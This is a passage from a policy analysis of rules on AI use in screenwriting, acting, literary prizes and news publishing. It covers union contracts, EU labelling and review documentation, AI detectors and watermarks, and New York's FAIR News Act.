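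A writer may use AI only with the company's consent. The company cannot require a writer to use a program that generates script material, but it can require the use of one that checks for plagiarism. It must also tell the writer when it supplies AI-generated text as the basis for a script.

The guild reads that last duty broadly. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's guide for members, says that companies must also disclose AI-generated notes on a script. The clause itself covers unpublished written material that a company tells the writer to use as the basis for writing. Comments on a finished draft do not obviously fit that description, so a studio could contest the guild's reading.

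The contract and copyright law can classify the same page differently. If a screenwriter uses AI text in her script with the studio's consent, Article 72 treats the result as literary material rather than AI-produced material, so she gets the fee and the credit. The Copyright Office would still deny protection to passages she had only prompted, so the studio would have paid in full for text that anyone may copy. This is presumably why Article 72 lets the studio reject uses of AI that could harm the copyright.

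Guild members ratified a successor agreement in April 2026 with 90.38% in favour (WGA, 2026). It runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections. The only change to Article 72 requires companies to tell the guild when they license scripts to train AI, and to discuss the licence if the guild asks. Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), this duty covers only paid licences to an outside company for a commercial system open to the public, so a studio that trains a model for its own use does not have to report it.

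A writer who meets undisclosed AI material can report it to the guild, which can file a grievance against the company. If the company and guild can't settle it, the guild takes the case to an arbitrator, whose decision the company has to accept. WGA East, the guild's eastern branch, notes that the company often does not know who complained, which matters because writers depend on getting the next job. But this process relies on writers recognizing AI material, and a writer who receives a smooth but generic treatment (a prose outline of a film) may have no way of knowing that AI wrote it. The guild also has a source of information besides its members, because companies must meet with it at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI.

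### An actor's consent

The choice that matters for actors is whether someone else may use their face or voice. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, won consent rules for digital replicas in 2023. Its *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines a replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. A producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at hiring if that is later. The actor must consent to a reasonably specific description of the use, and the producer must ask again before using the replica in another project or in a different way.

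The consent must also stand out from the rest of the contract, and the actor signs or initials it separately. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in its *FAQs on AI* that the employer owns the replica and that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who will not be scanned. A star can refuse the scan and keep the part, but an actor with two lines probably can't, so for her the rule mostly ensures that she knows what she is agreeing to.

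A new agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, and members approved it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which predates the vote, lists several changes that close gaps in the consent rules:

- A replica that a producer makes from ordinary footage, without a scan, now has the same protection as a scanned one.
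- Producers may alter a performance without new consent only within the script that the actor had received by the day of the scene. A later rewrite no longer counts.
- Producers need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. The 2023 contract let them do it without asking.
- In a strike, producers may not use a replica where the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Under the old rules, consent given before a strike remained good during it.

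Advance consent is also a form of approval, but the actor gives it based only on a description of the scene. The tighter definition of "scripted" reduces this weakness but does not remove it, because an actor who agreed to a replica falling from a roof has not seen how the fall will look. A European distributor must still label realistic replicas even if the actor has consented.

Synthetic performers are AI-made characters that look human but resemble no identifiable actor, so there is nobody to ask for consent. Instead, a producer has to notify the union and bargain with it. Under the 2026 terms, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, and they must show that value even by comparison with a digital replica of a real actor. The union can take a breach to arbitration and seek damages above the wage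 the producer saved. According to RedShark News, union leaders argue that this will confine synthetics to a few edge cases. They may be right, but the summary of the terms does not define "significant additional value", and its meaning will depend on the first arbitrators to apply it.

The union also handles breaches of the replica rules, filing a grievance on the actor's behalf. In 2026 it secured a rule that a producer who sells a replica stays responsible for the obligations attached to it unless the union approves the buyer. The buyer must accept the replica rules, including arbitration, in writing.

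### Prize rules

The major prizes have different rules on how much human work they require and which part of an entry the requirement applies to. The rules are reissued every year, and those described below are for the 2026 awards.

For the Oscars presented in March 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said that generative AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". It left its members to judge how central a human was to the creative authorship. Adrien Brody had won best actor a year earlier for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to refine his Hungarian pronunciation.

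Since 2023, the Recording Academy has allowed only human creators to win Grammys. A recording may contain AI material, but the human part has to be meaningful and relevant to the category, so a song with generated vocals could compete for its writing but not for its singing. The Beatles' *Now and Then*, for which engineers used machine learning to extract John Lennon's voice from an old tape, won a Grammy in 2025. The Academy's test resembles the Copyright Office's, since both bodies identify what a person contributed and recognize only that.

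Literary prizes have gone further. In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, first announced that it would exclude only works written entirely by a language model and that other authors should disclose any use of one. Members protested, and within days the association excluded every work written even partly with such a tool. Under that rule the picture book above is ineligible because of page 9, and probably also because of the ten chatbot plots.

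Such a rule can penalise the wrong people. In November 2025 the organisers of New Zealand's national book awards, the Ockhams, excluded two books of fiction, by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither, from the 2026 prize because their covers contained AI-generated images. No one suggested that either author had used AI to write. The publisher had commissioned the covers, and the organisers had added the AI rule in August, when the designs were already finished. Protecting illustrators is a reasonable aim, but the rule penalised two authors for a choice they had not made. A prize that followed the Grammy approach would have judged the fiction by its text.

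### Does AI make stories more alike?

Authorship rules mostly protect individuals, but readers also have an interest in human authorship. If many writers take their ideas from the same few models, books may become more alike even as each one improves.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by people working alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher could develop the story. The less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar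 to one another than those written without them.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and an eight-sentence story gives a writer little room to depart from her initial idea. Later work has mostly confirmed the direction of the effect, at least for ordinary use. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed an earlier set of experiments and found that the ideas of people using ChatGPT were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. When asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine people independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

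The effect may also persist after people stop using the tool. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, gave about 1,100 people creative tasks with or without a language model, then had everyone finish unaided. The model improved results while people were using it, but afterwards they tended to do no better, and on some measures worse, than those who had never used it.

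Stories written with AI ideas can still be diverse, however. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the story experiment, but took the plot ideas from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds, ways of thinking and tastes in genre. Ideas from a single persona were nearly identical, but ideas from different personas varied widely, and the stories people wrote from them were as diverse as stories written without AI. So the sameness of AI-assisted stories comes at least partly from everybody asking the same model in the same way.

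These studies measured what happened when people took ideas from a model, but none of them tested a rule. The Copyright Office regards taking ideas this way as harmless, while the Nebula organisers do not. Requiring a human to write every sentence would do little for variety if all the writers started from the same suggested plot.

### Room for experiment, and the problem of proof

Writers who experiment with AI have a fair complaint about rules of this kind. A novelist who creates ten quarrelling AI characters and writes her own interpretation of their argument is doing something new and making many decisions. A strict prize rule treats her the same as someone who submits the output of a one-sentence prompt. Studio writers need permission before they can try anything similar. These writers also argue that compliance is hard to check, because a finished page does not show how its author made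 it, so the rules will mostly catch honest people who disclose their use of AI.

The first half of the complaint has much more force against some rules than others. Copyright law lets Allen make, show and sell his picture, but he can't use it to stop others from copying the picture. The writers' contract leaves the choice to use AI with the writer, subject to the company's consent, and protects her pay if she uses it. A ban on any AI involvement does burden experiment, so prize organisers should have a reason for it related to what the prize honours. Some do, because a jury cannot easily reward a person's command of language if part of the language came from elsewhere.

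Whether anyone can check compliance also depends on the rule. An actor doesn't need a detection tool to recognize her face in a film she never agreed to. A grievance against a studio is harder to prove, but studios keep drafts, emails and invoices, and the guild can demand information relevant to its claim. Copyright registration relies on applicants to declare AI material truthfully, and those who knowingly make a false statement can lose the registration when they sue someone for copying.

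Prize organisers have the least evidence of how a work was written. They usually have only the manuscript and the author's word, and software that claims to recognise AI writing is too unreliable to settle a dispute. Bransford fears false accusations, which he expects to hit unusual writers hardest, and this concern is strongest for prizes. Organisers can still ask entrants to declare what they used AI for, and ask for notes and earlier drafts if someone raises a specific doubt. A writer who discarded her drafts should not lose a prize for that alone. Some entrants will cheat undetected, as some did with ghostwriters.

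## How an organisation can prove that a review took place

A publisher that claims to have reviewed an AI text can't prove it with the text alone, because the text doesn't show whether anyone checked it. Prize organisers who doubt an author have the same problem with her manuscript, so they can ask for her notes and earlier drafts. Suppose the AI system had got everything right in its report on the swimming pool. At one newspaper, the council reporter compares the draft with the minutes, finds nothing to correct and signs it off. At another, nobody opens the draft before it goes online. Both newspapers publish the same article, but only the first may leave off the label.

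Mistakes in a published text don't prove whether anyone reviewed it. A wrong vote count suggests that nobody checked the minutes, but careful reviewers miss errors too. The evidence has to come from outside the text, in practice from the organisation's records or from software that logs who approved what. People who can see neither sometimes turn to AI detectors and watermarks, but these only help to show whether AI wrote the text.

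### Three versions of the paperwork

Each version of the EU's Code of Practice required less evidence of review than the one before. The first draft, published on 17 December 2025, exempted publishers from labelling only if they documented the person with editorial responsibility, the review measures, the date of approval and a reference to the final approved version, according to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*.

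Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, called the draft's compliance requirements "new and heavy" and noted that companies would have to show their documents to EU authorities on request. It also says the logs would identify the human reviewer. The other descriptions of the draft mention only the person with editorial responsibility, who at a newspaper is usually the editor-in-chief. If they are right, a publisher could have put the same name on every record without recording who had read each text.

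In March, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) cut the list to two items in the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They asked for "minimal documentation" that AI texts had undergone review, but neither item concerned any particular text. The final Code resolved this mismatch by dropping the request for such proof.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
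|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds editorial responsibility | Required | Required | Required |
| Overview of review measures and staff | Required | Required | Required |
| Date of approval | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Reference to the final version | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| What the documents must show | That the text had human review or editorial control | That AI texts had human review or editorial control | That the organisation has a suitable policy |

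In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues state that signatories need not document individual reviews, though they may record more if they wish. Media firms can rely on their existing procedures instead of writing a new policy. The drafters explained the general direction in March, when they turned elements of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act into voluntary measures. The revision was meant to reduce the burden of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

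Under the Commission's guidelines, an editorial policy alone does not earn the exemption, but signatories to the Code need to document little more than a policy and a responsible person. A company can therefore have complete paperwork and still be unable to show that anyone read a given article.

### Who should have to keep a log

The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists opposed the first draft in a joint letter, *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026). They argued that the law and press ethics already govern editorial control, and that requiring publishers to document it to qualify for the exemption would give the state indirect oversight of editorial decisions. They also said the proposal undermined the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They wanted a presumption that media outlets that meet the legal responsibility requirement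 also exercise editorial control.

The worry about state oversight is reasonable. The first draft, reproduced in the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati dall'intelligenza* (2025), also required signatories to cooperate with market surveillance authorities and with other parties interested in whether content was properly labelled, including media regulators, online platforms and fact-checkers. The presumption is less convincing, because the Sun-Times had a publisher, an editor and a reputation to lose, yet nobody there read the "Heat Index" supplement.

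The final Code recognises a separate argument, source protection, that is missing from the unions' letter. None of the four items in the first draft would normally have revealed a source, since a name, a date and a version number give little indication of where a story came from. A note of what the reviewer checked the text against would make a log most convincing, but it could also reveal a source. If the note reads "rang the deputy treasurer, 21:10", an authority that obtains the log can identify the source.

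Small publishers also have to consider how much time record-keeping takes. If a local news site publishes 20 AI-assisted texts a day and an editor spends 30 seconds logging each one, that takes ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year, which is a lot for a staff of two. Publishing software that records the name, time and version automatically removes almost all of this work. The time required is therefore a good argument against a compulsory form but a weak one against keeping any record. A blogger who prompts, checks and publishes alone gains the least from a log, because nobody else can confirm that the review took place.

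The main reason to keep a review log is that complaints arrive late. A councillor may complain in November about a report from May, by which time the reporter has checked hundreds of others and can't remember what he did with this one. A log also lets the newsroom count how often each tool needs correcting. But anyone can fill in a log without reading the text, and a publisher may welcome a log that makes careless reviewers look careful.

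Overall, the final Code is right not to make newspapers log each review for the authorities, because the harm to the press could be serious and the log would prove less than it seems to. The argument is weaker for a listed company that publishes AI-written investor reports, because it has no journalistic sources to protect and already keeps records of who approved its accounts.

### A minimal record

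A publisher that chooses to keep a log can do so in five short entries. This log is for the Dutch report on the swimming pool.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The AI draft | Saved copy, 4 May, 15:58 | What the reviewer was given |
| The approved version | Saved copy with its digital fingerprint | Whether anyone changed the text after sign-off |
| The reviewer | The reporter who covers the council | That the reviewer knew the subject |
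| What the reviewer checked it against | Council minutes; one phone call | That the review went beyond grammar |
| Decision and time | Approved with corrections, 4 May, 16:42 | That the review came before publication |

The record omits the name of the councillor the reporter rang, which belongs in the reporter's own notes, under whatever legal protection those notes have. The record also omits the company with editorial responsibility, because it is the same for every article and is already in the policy.

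A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different string. When the web desk has the AI shorten a paragraph the next morning, the page's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one, and the system can alert the reporter before readers see the false closing date again. Fixing a typing error triggers the same alert, so a mismatch is only a reason to compare the two versions.

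A publisher could write any of its internal records after a complaint arrives, and fingerprints can help with this problem too. The publisher can send the fingerprint of each day's log to an outside body, such as a press council. The body learns nothing about the log's contents, but months later it can confirm that the log has not changed since that day, though not that the entries were true when somebody typed them.

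### Software that demands an override

Press Gazette, the British trade title, has tried to build such a trail into its publishing system. Its MadeByHumans software, developed with Flip-Pay, a Dublin company that runs its paywall, launched in 2026. It scans text, images, video and audio before publication and warns the editor if it finds signs of AI. The editor has to override the warning to publish a flagged article or photo. The system records each review and interaction, so the publisher can later see which checks were made.

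Press Gazette built the tool after finding more than 1,000 published articles that relied on AI-generated comments from supposed experts. In its survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Articles on its own site now have a "human made" badge that links to a certificate.

Press Gazette believes it was the first news title to obtain such a certificate, and it calls itself "independently verified". But MadeByHumans is a 50/50 joint venture between Press Gazette and Flip-Pay, so Press Gazette half-owns the company that certifies its articles. Press Gazette's reports are also the main public account of how the tool works. In them, Press Gazette writes that the tool helps publishers comply with the "EU Data Act", which presumably means the AI Act, since the Data Act covers access to data from connected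 devices.

The override is useful evidence that an editor saw a warning and decided to publish anyway. Unless the software makes her give a reason, the override doesn't show whether she rang the author, looked up the quotations or checked nothing. When an article raises no warning, the audit trail may contain only an automatic scan, and under the Commission's guidelines automated checking does not count as human review.

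The tool suits a newsroom that wants to keep AI writing out. At a newspaper like the Plain Dealer, where AI drafts articles from reporters' notes, the tool would presumably flag many drafts, and editors would soon override the warnings from habit. Such a newspaper could make the override a proper sign-off by having the editor record what she checked the draft against.

### What a detector's flag is worth

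MadeByHumans depends on detectors from two other companies, Pangram for text and Identifai for images, video and audio. Identifai reports that its main image model is 99.8% accurate and its audio model 91.8%, which means the audio model is wrong about one time in twelve. Pangram claims that its latest version, Pangram 4, wrongly flags one human text in 10,000.

Independent researchers have found that the best detectors of AI-written text have become much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on various kinds of human and AI passages. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text disguised by "humanizer" software. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5%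 or less without missing much more AI text. The open-source detector did worse than the commercial ones. These results are for the detectors and language models of 2025, and both have changed since.

A detector with a low average error rate can also be wrong much more often about one group of writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Those tools are now old, but a newsroom with many freelancers who write in a second language should test its detector on their work before relying on it.

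Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags if few of the texts it checks come from AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If s is the share of articles that AI wrote, the share of flags that are right is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.01(1 − s)).

The table applies this to 10,000 articles.

| | AI wrote 9% | AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 900 | 100 |
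| AI articles the detector flags | 810 | 90 |
| Human articles the detector flags | 91 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 48% |

The same detector's flags are right nine times out of ten at the first publisher and about half the time at the second, which has the stricter newsroom. An editor there who treated each flag as proof would accuse more honest writers than dishonest ones. The false-alarm rate matters most. If it really were one in 10,000, about 99% of the flags would be right even at the second publisher.

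The 9% in the example comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which used the Pangram detector to check 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classified about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, on topics such as weather and technology, and in certain ownership groups. In The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Pangram staff were among the co-authors, so the study is not an independent test of the detector.

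An estimate like this can be accurate even if many individual flags are wrong. In the 9% column, the detector misses 90 AI articles and wrongly flags 91 human ones. The total of 901 is almost exactly right only because these errors nearly cancel, and about a tenth of the flagged articles are human-written. In the 1% column, the errors don't cancel, and the detector flags 189 articles, nearly twice the true number.

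The researchers also read 100 flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. This shows how little American readers learn about AI use, but it does not show how many of the other 95 articles an editor had checked. If a European newspaper published the same articles today, a missing label would not by itself show a breach. A regulator could use a detector to decide which publishers to ask about their reviews, but would still need the publishers' answers.

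### Watermarks

A watermark is better evidence of origin than a detector's guess, because the AI system puts it there on purpose. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves each time the model picks one, and the model is slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers don't notice, but somebody with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half.

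In a text of 200 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces), chance would put about 100 in the half that the watermark favours, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that and would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. If an editor rewrites half of the text in her own words, the expected count falls to about 115. A person writing without AI would reach 115 about once in fifty texts, so the watermark is now only weak evidence that AI was used.

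A watermark shows that a model was involved in producing a text, though heavy rewriting can hide this. A weak watermark doesn't necessarily mean that a person worked on the text. Someone could have a second, unmarked AI system paraphrase an article without reading it themselves, and this may remove the watermark. A reporter who checks every sentence against the minutes and finds no errors leaves the watermark intact.

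The absence of a watermark is even weaker evidence that a review took place. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt text of fewer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) because current techniques can't mark it reliably, so a 120-word news summary could come straight from a model with no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues also let providers restrict detection tools for ordinary text to verified experts, so readers may be unable to check for a watermark. AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply.

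Files that can hold extra data, such as images and some documents, can also contain a digitally signed note of how a system made or altered them. In its comments on the second draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, proposed making information about the tools, models, operations and their sequence mandatory in this note, and treating personal data separately to protect privacy. The final Code kept fuller information of this kind optional. A complete note would help an editor review a photograph by showing that AI had altered it twice, and in what order, but it would not record whether she had looked at it.

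### Edit histories and reading times

Publishing software often records every change to a text and when each person opened and approved it. Some edits are strong evidence of review. If a reporter changes a vote count from 19–12 to 17–14 and makes a closing date conditional on new funding, he has almost certainly consulted the minutes or someone who has. A history that shows only changes to punctuation and spelling suggests that somebody only proofread the article, although the facts may already have been right.

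An empty edit history is harder to interpret. The editor of Bergens Tidende estimates that only about one AI summary in ten needs a fix, so most of the newspaper's summaries would show no edits even after a proper check. If managers counted edits as proof of work, reviewers would learn to swap a few adjectives in every text. The history also records which account made a change but not where the new words came from, so it wouldn't show that an editor had pasted in a correction suggested by a chatbot.

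Reading time is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A 600-word draft takes about two and a half minutes to read, so an editor who approved one nine seconds after opening it didn't read it on that screen, though she may have read a printout. But a reporter who knows the story can legitimately approve a short summary in a few seconds, as some do in Bergen. A draft that stayed open for forty minutes may have been read carefully, or the editor may have been away from her desk. Longer reviews aren't reliably better either, since total time had almost no correlation with accuracy among Beck's participants.

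A manager can learn more from review logs about a whole shift than about a single article. Forty drafts of 600 words take 100 minutes just to read. If the log shows that one editor opened and approved all forty in an hour, she can't have read every word, and anyone who relied on her sign-off should have the drafts checked again.

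## Enforcement by regulators and legislatures

A review log can expose a careless check only if someone with the power to demand the log asks for it. In the EU, national regulators can ask a publisher why an AI-written text has no label. A New York bill originally required news companies to have a person review AI-made stories, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2026.

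### Who supervises the EU rule

Each EU country designates market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. They enforce Article 50 with powers from the AI Act and from Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on product checks. These powers suit toys better than newspapers, because an inspector can buy a toy and test it in a laboratory but has to ask a newspaper whether anyone reviewed an article.

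The European Commission's AI Office supervises labels on published content only where the publisher also built the AI system and its underlying model, so it will rarely deal with a newspaper. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Data protection and consumer regulators keep their own powers, so one newspaper article may fall under several authorities.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty falls on the publishing company, and a journalist who follows its instructions does not count as a separate deployer. It also applies to publishers outside the EU that foresee people in the EU using their AI output. A Belgian regulator can write to such a publisher but will struggle to collect a fine if it has no assets in Europe.

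### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the Commission's page on the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues, a senior executive signs by filling in a form and emailing it to the AI Office, and a newspaper can sign only the chapter on labelling.

When authorities supervise a signatory, they concentrate on whether it has followed the Code. A publisher that has not signed has to explain its measures by other means. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Authorities may also reduce a fine if the offender has carried out commitments in the Code. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the easier way of showing compliance for that section.

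A weakness of the lighter scrutiny is that Commitment 4 lets a media firm rely on its existing procedures, so an authority that checks only compliance with the Code may read the firm's editorial policy and never ask whether anyone read the article. The Commission wrote its guidelines and the page on the Code before the duty began on 2 August 2026, and neither includes a list of signatories or a decided case.

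### A complaint about the swimming pool

Suppose a swimmer in the Belgian town reads in October that the pool "will close in 2028". She knows that the council made the closure conditional on funding, and the newspaper says on its website that it uses AI to draft reports about the council. The article has no AI label, so she complains to the national authority. She can do this without having suffered a loss, because Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to suspect a violation. The authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not guarantee her a ruling.

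The authority confirms that the rule covers the report, then asks the newspaper why the page has no label. The newspaper replies that its reporter reviewed the text and that the company holds editorial responsibility, and it sends the log. The log shows that the reporter approved the first version, but nobody approved the paragraph that the AI shortened the next morning. The newspaper therefore broke the rule by leaving the page unlabelled.

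If the reporter had checked the new paragraph but overlooked the date, the swimmer's complaint would have failed even though she was right about the pool. She would have had to write to the newspaper to get the date corrected.

A newspaper without a log could offer only the reporter's recollection as evidence of review. The Code does not require a record of each review, but the Commission expects publishers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a missing record could count against the newspaper in a close case.

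After finding a breach, the authority decides whether to impose a fine. It considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the publisher acted negligently or on purpose, and how much it cooperated. If a newspaper had one unlabelled paragraph online for a day and handed over its records, the authority seems likely to instruct it to add a label. A site that published thousands of unlabelled articles and invented its reviewers would risk a fine near the maximum.

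### How high the fine can go

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower. The EU's usual definition of these enterprises is companies with fewer than 250 staff and, in most cases, a turnover of no more than €50 million.

| Publisher | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
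|---|---|---|---|
| Local news site | €400,000 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Regional publisher, just within the small-firm limit | €50 million | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Regional publisher, just above the limit | €55 million | €1.65 million | €15 million |
| International media group | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

The maximum fine rises tenfold when a publisher outgrows the definition, although authorities also have to consider the interests of somewhat larger firms. For the local news site, €12,000 is much less than an editor's annual salary, but the site can comply without an editor by adding a label. The fine therefore only has to outweigh any loss of readers caused by the label.

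Public bodies face different limits on fines. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine its own public bodies, so a ministry that publishes unlabelled AI text may face no fine.

### New York's order to review

Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the New York FAIR News Act on 7 July 2025, and Assemblymember Nily Rozic introduced a matching bill in August. They presented the legislation publicly in February 2026 with the backing of unions for writers, actors, directors and journalists. Under the bill, a human employee with editorial control would have to review every AI-made story, recording and image before publication, according to TheWrap's *WGA, SAG-AFTRA, NewsGuild and DGA Endorse New York State Legislation* (2026).

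The original bill, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required human review of news content created "in whole or in material part" by generative AI. The reviewer had to be a worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify what the system proposed. An article substantially written by AI needed both review and a label unless it was eligible for copyright.

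The bill would also have required news companies to tell staff which AI tools they used and to seek consent before training AI on a journalist's work. It would have barred them from letting AI lead to dismissals or shorter hours.

The bill's oversight rule was weak. It required the reviewer to have authority but not knowledge of the subject, did not specify what she had to check, and set no penalty for a news company that skipped the review.

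### The text that passed

The Senate passed the bill on 4 June 2026 and the Assembly passed it the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025). Whittaker (2026), in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, gives the votes as 53 to 7 and 130 to 1. The successive official versions of the bill, called prints, show that the review requirement was dropped, although reports differ on this.

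| Print | Human review before publication | Label for readers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate 8451, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assembly 8962 and 8962-A | Yes, a section on oversight | Yes | No |
| Senate 8451-A, by late May 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Senate 8451-B and Assembly 8962-B, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

The Senate had already cut the review section from its "A" print, but the Assembly's "A" print still included it, according to the contents lists in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025). Anyone reading the Assembly's "A" print would have thought the bill still required review. Both chambers passed the "B" text.

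Some supporters also described the bill as if it were still the earlier version. After the vote, Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* quoted the NewsGuild of New York as saying that news organisations would have to tell workers when and how they used AI, a duty that legislators had removed. In the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), a labour leader credited the bill with "ensuring oversight", but the sponsors' account mentions only disclosure. The sponsors call the bill "legally sound", which may hint at why they shortened it. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) also describes the final bill as only a labelling law.

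The text in the New York State Senate's final print requires a notice on news content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", either at the top of the page or spoken at the start of a recording. The rule covers sport, weather, traffic and entertainment as well as politics. It applies to any such content accessible in New York, which on its face includes foreign newspapers' websites.

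New York would require no label on content that is eligible for copyright registration. Copyright covers only what a person wrote, so publishers would be exempt for writing the content, whereas the EU exempts them for checking it. The Belgian reporter who checked the council report does not have to label it in the EU. In New York, his few factual corrections might be too minor to qualify for copyright, and the report would then need a label. A colleague who rewrote every sentence without checking the minutes would be exempt in New York, and the report would give readers the wrong vote without a label.

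Fahy told the Senate that tools such as spell checkers do not count. Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, asked what "substantially composed" meant and who would decide. The bill does not answer either question or specify who has to add the label. If it had covered the "Heat Index" supplement, a court would have had to decide whether the newspapers or King Features had to add the label.

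The state attorney general would enforce the rule and could issue subpoenas. After giving the publisher five days' notice, she could ask a judge for an injunction without proving that anyone had been harmed. The judge could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The text does not specify whether each article counts as a separate offence. If it does, a site that posted 200 unlabelled AI articles could owe $996,000.

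### Why publishers object and what supporters reply

American courts protect newspapers strongly against government instructions about what to print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers carry replies from candidates they had criticised. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal support group for journalists, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the New York label would likewise make a news organisation adopt "the government's preferred messaging". New York already requires notices on advertisements with AI-made performers, but Rottman points out that commercial speech has less protection than editorial speech.

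His organisation had made a related argument against a 2022 New York law on hateful comments online, which a federal district court had temporarily blocked. In a brief quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The First Amendment challenge to New York's platform disclosure law*, the organisation argued that forcing publishers to disclose or alter their editorial standards burdens speech by making publishing costlier or riskier and by taking away publishers' freedom to describe their practices in their own terms.

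These arguments apply more strongly to mandatory review, which would regulate how an editor works before she may publish, rather than just what appears on the page. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to find out who read a story, when, and against which evidence, even though the story might be about the attorney general. Borrello feared politically motivated cases even under the labelling bill. FIRE, a free-expression group that called for a veto, warned that the bill could discourage critical coverage of the officials who enforce it.

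Rottman also fears that the power to seek injunctions could be used for censorship. A publisher could presumably end the violation by adding the label, so the danger is greatest when the two sides disagree about whether AI wrote the story. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Straight Arrow that there is no reliable way to tell, so any journalist's work could come under investigation.

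Publishers also worry about the commercial effects. Diane Kennedy, head of the New York News Publishers Association, complained that an accurate story written with AI would have to carry a notice that makes it look untrustworthy. In a Gallup survey that Straight Arrow cites, more than a third of respondents said such a disclosure would reduce their trust, and 7% said it would increase it.

Supporters reply that the voluntary system does not bind anyone. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms' AI guidelines are not enforceable and that newsrooms can change them at will. Many journalists evidently agree, since the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) lists The New York Times, Reuters and ProPublica among the newsrooms behind the bill. Two days after Fahy presented the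 bill, National Today, one of thousands of websites that imitate local news, reported that it had already become law. Fahy recognised the article as AI-generated.

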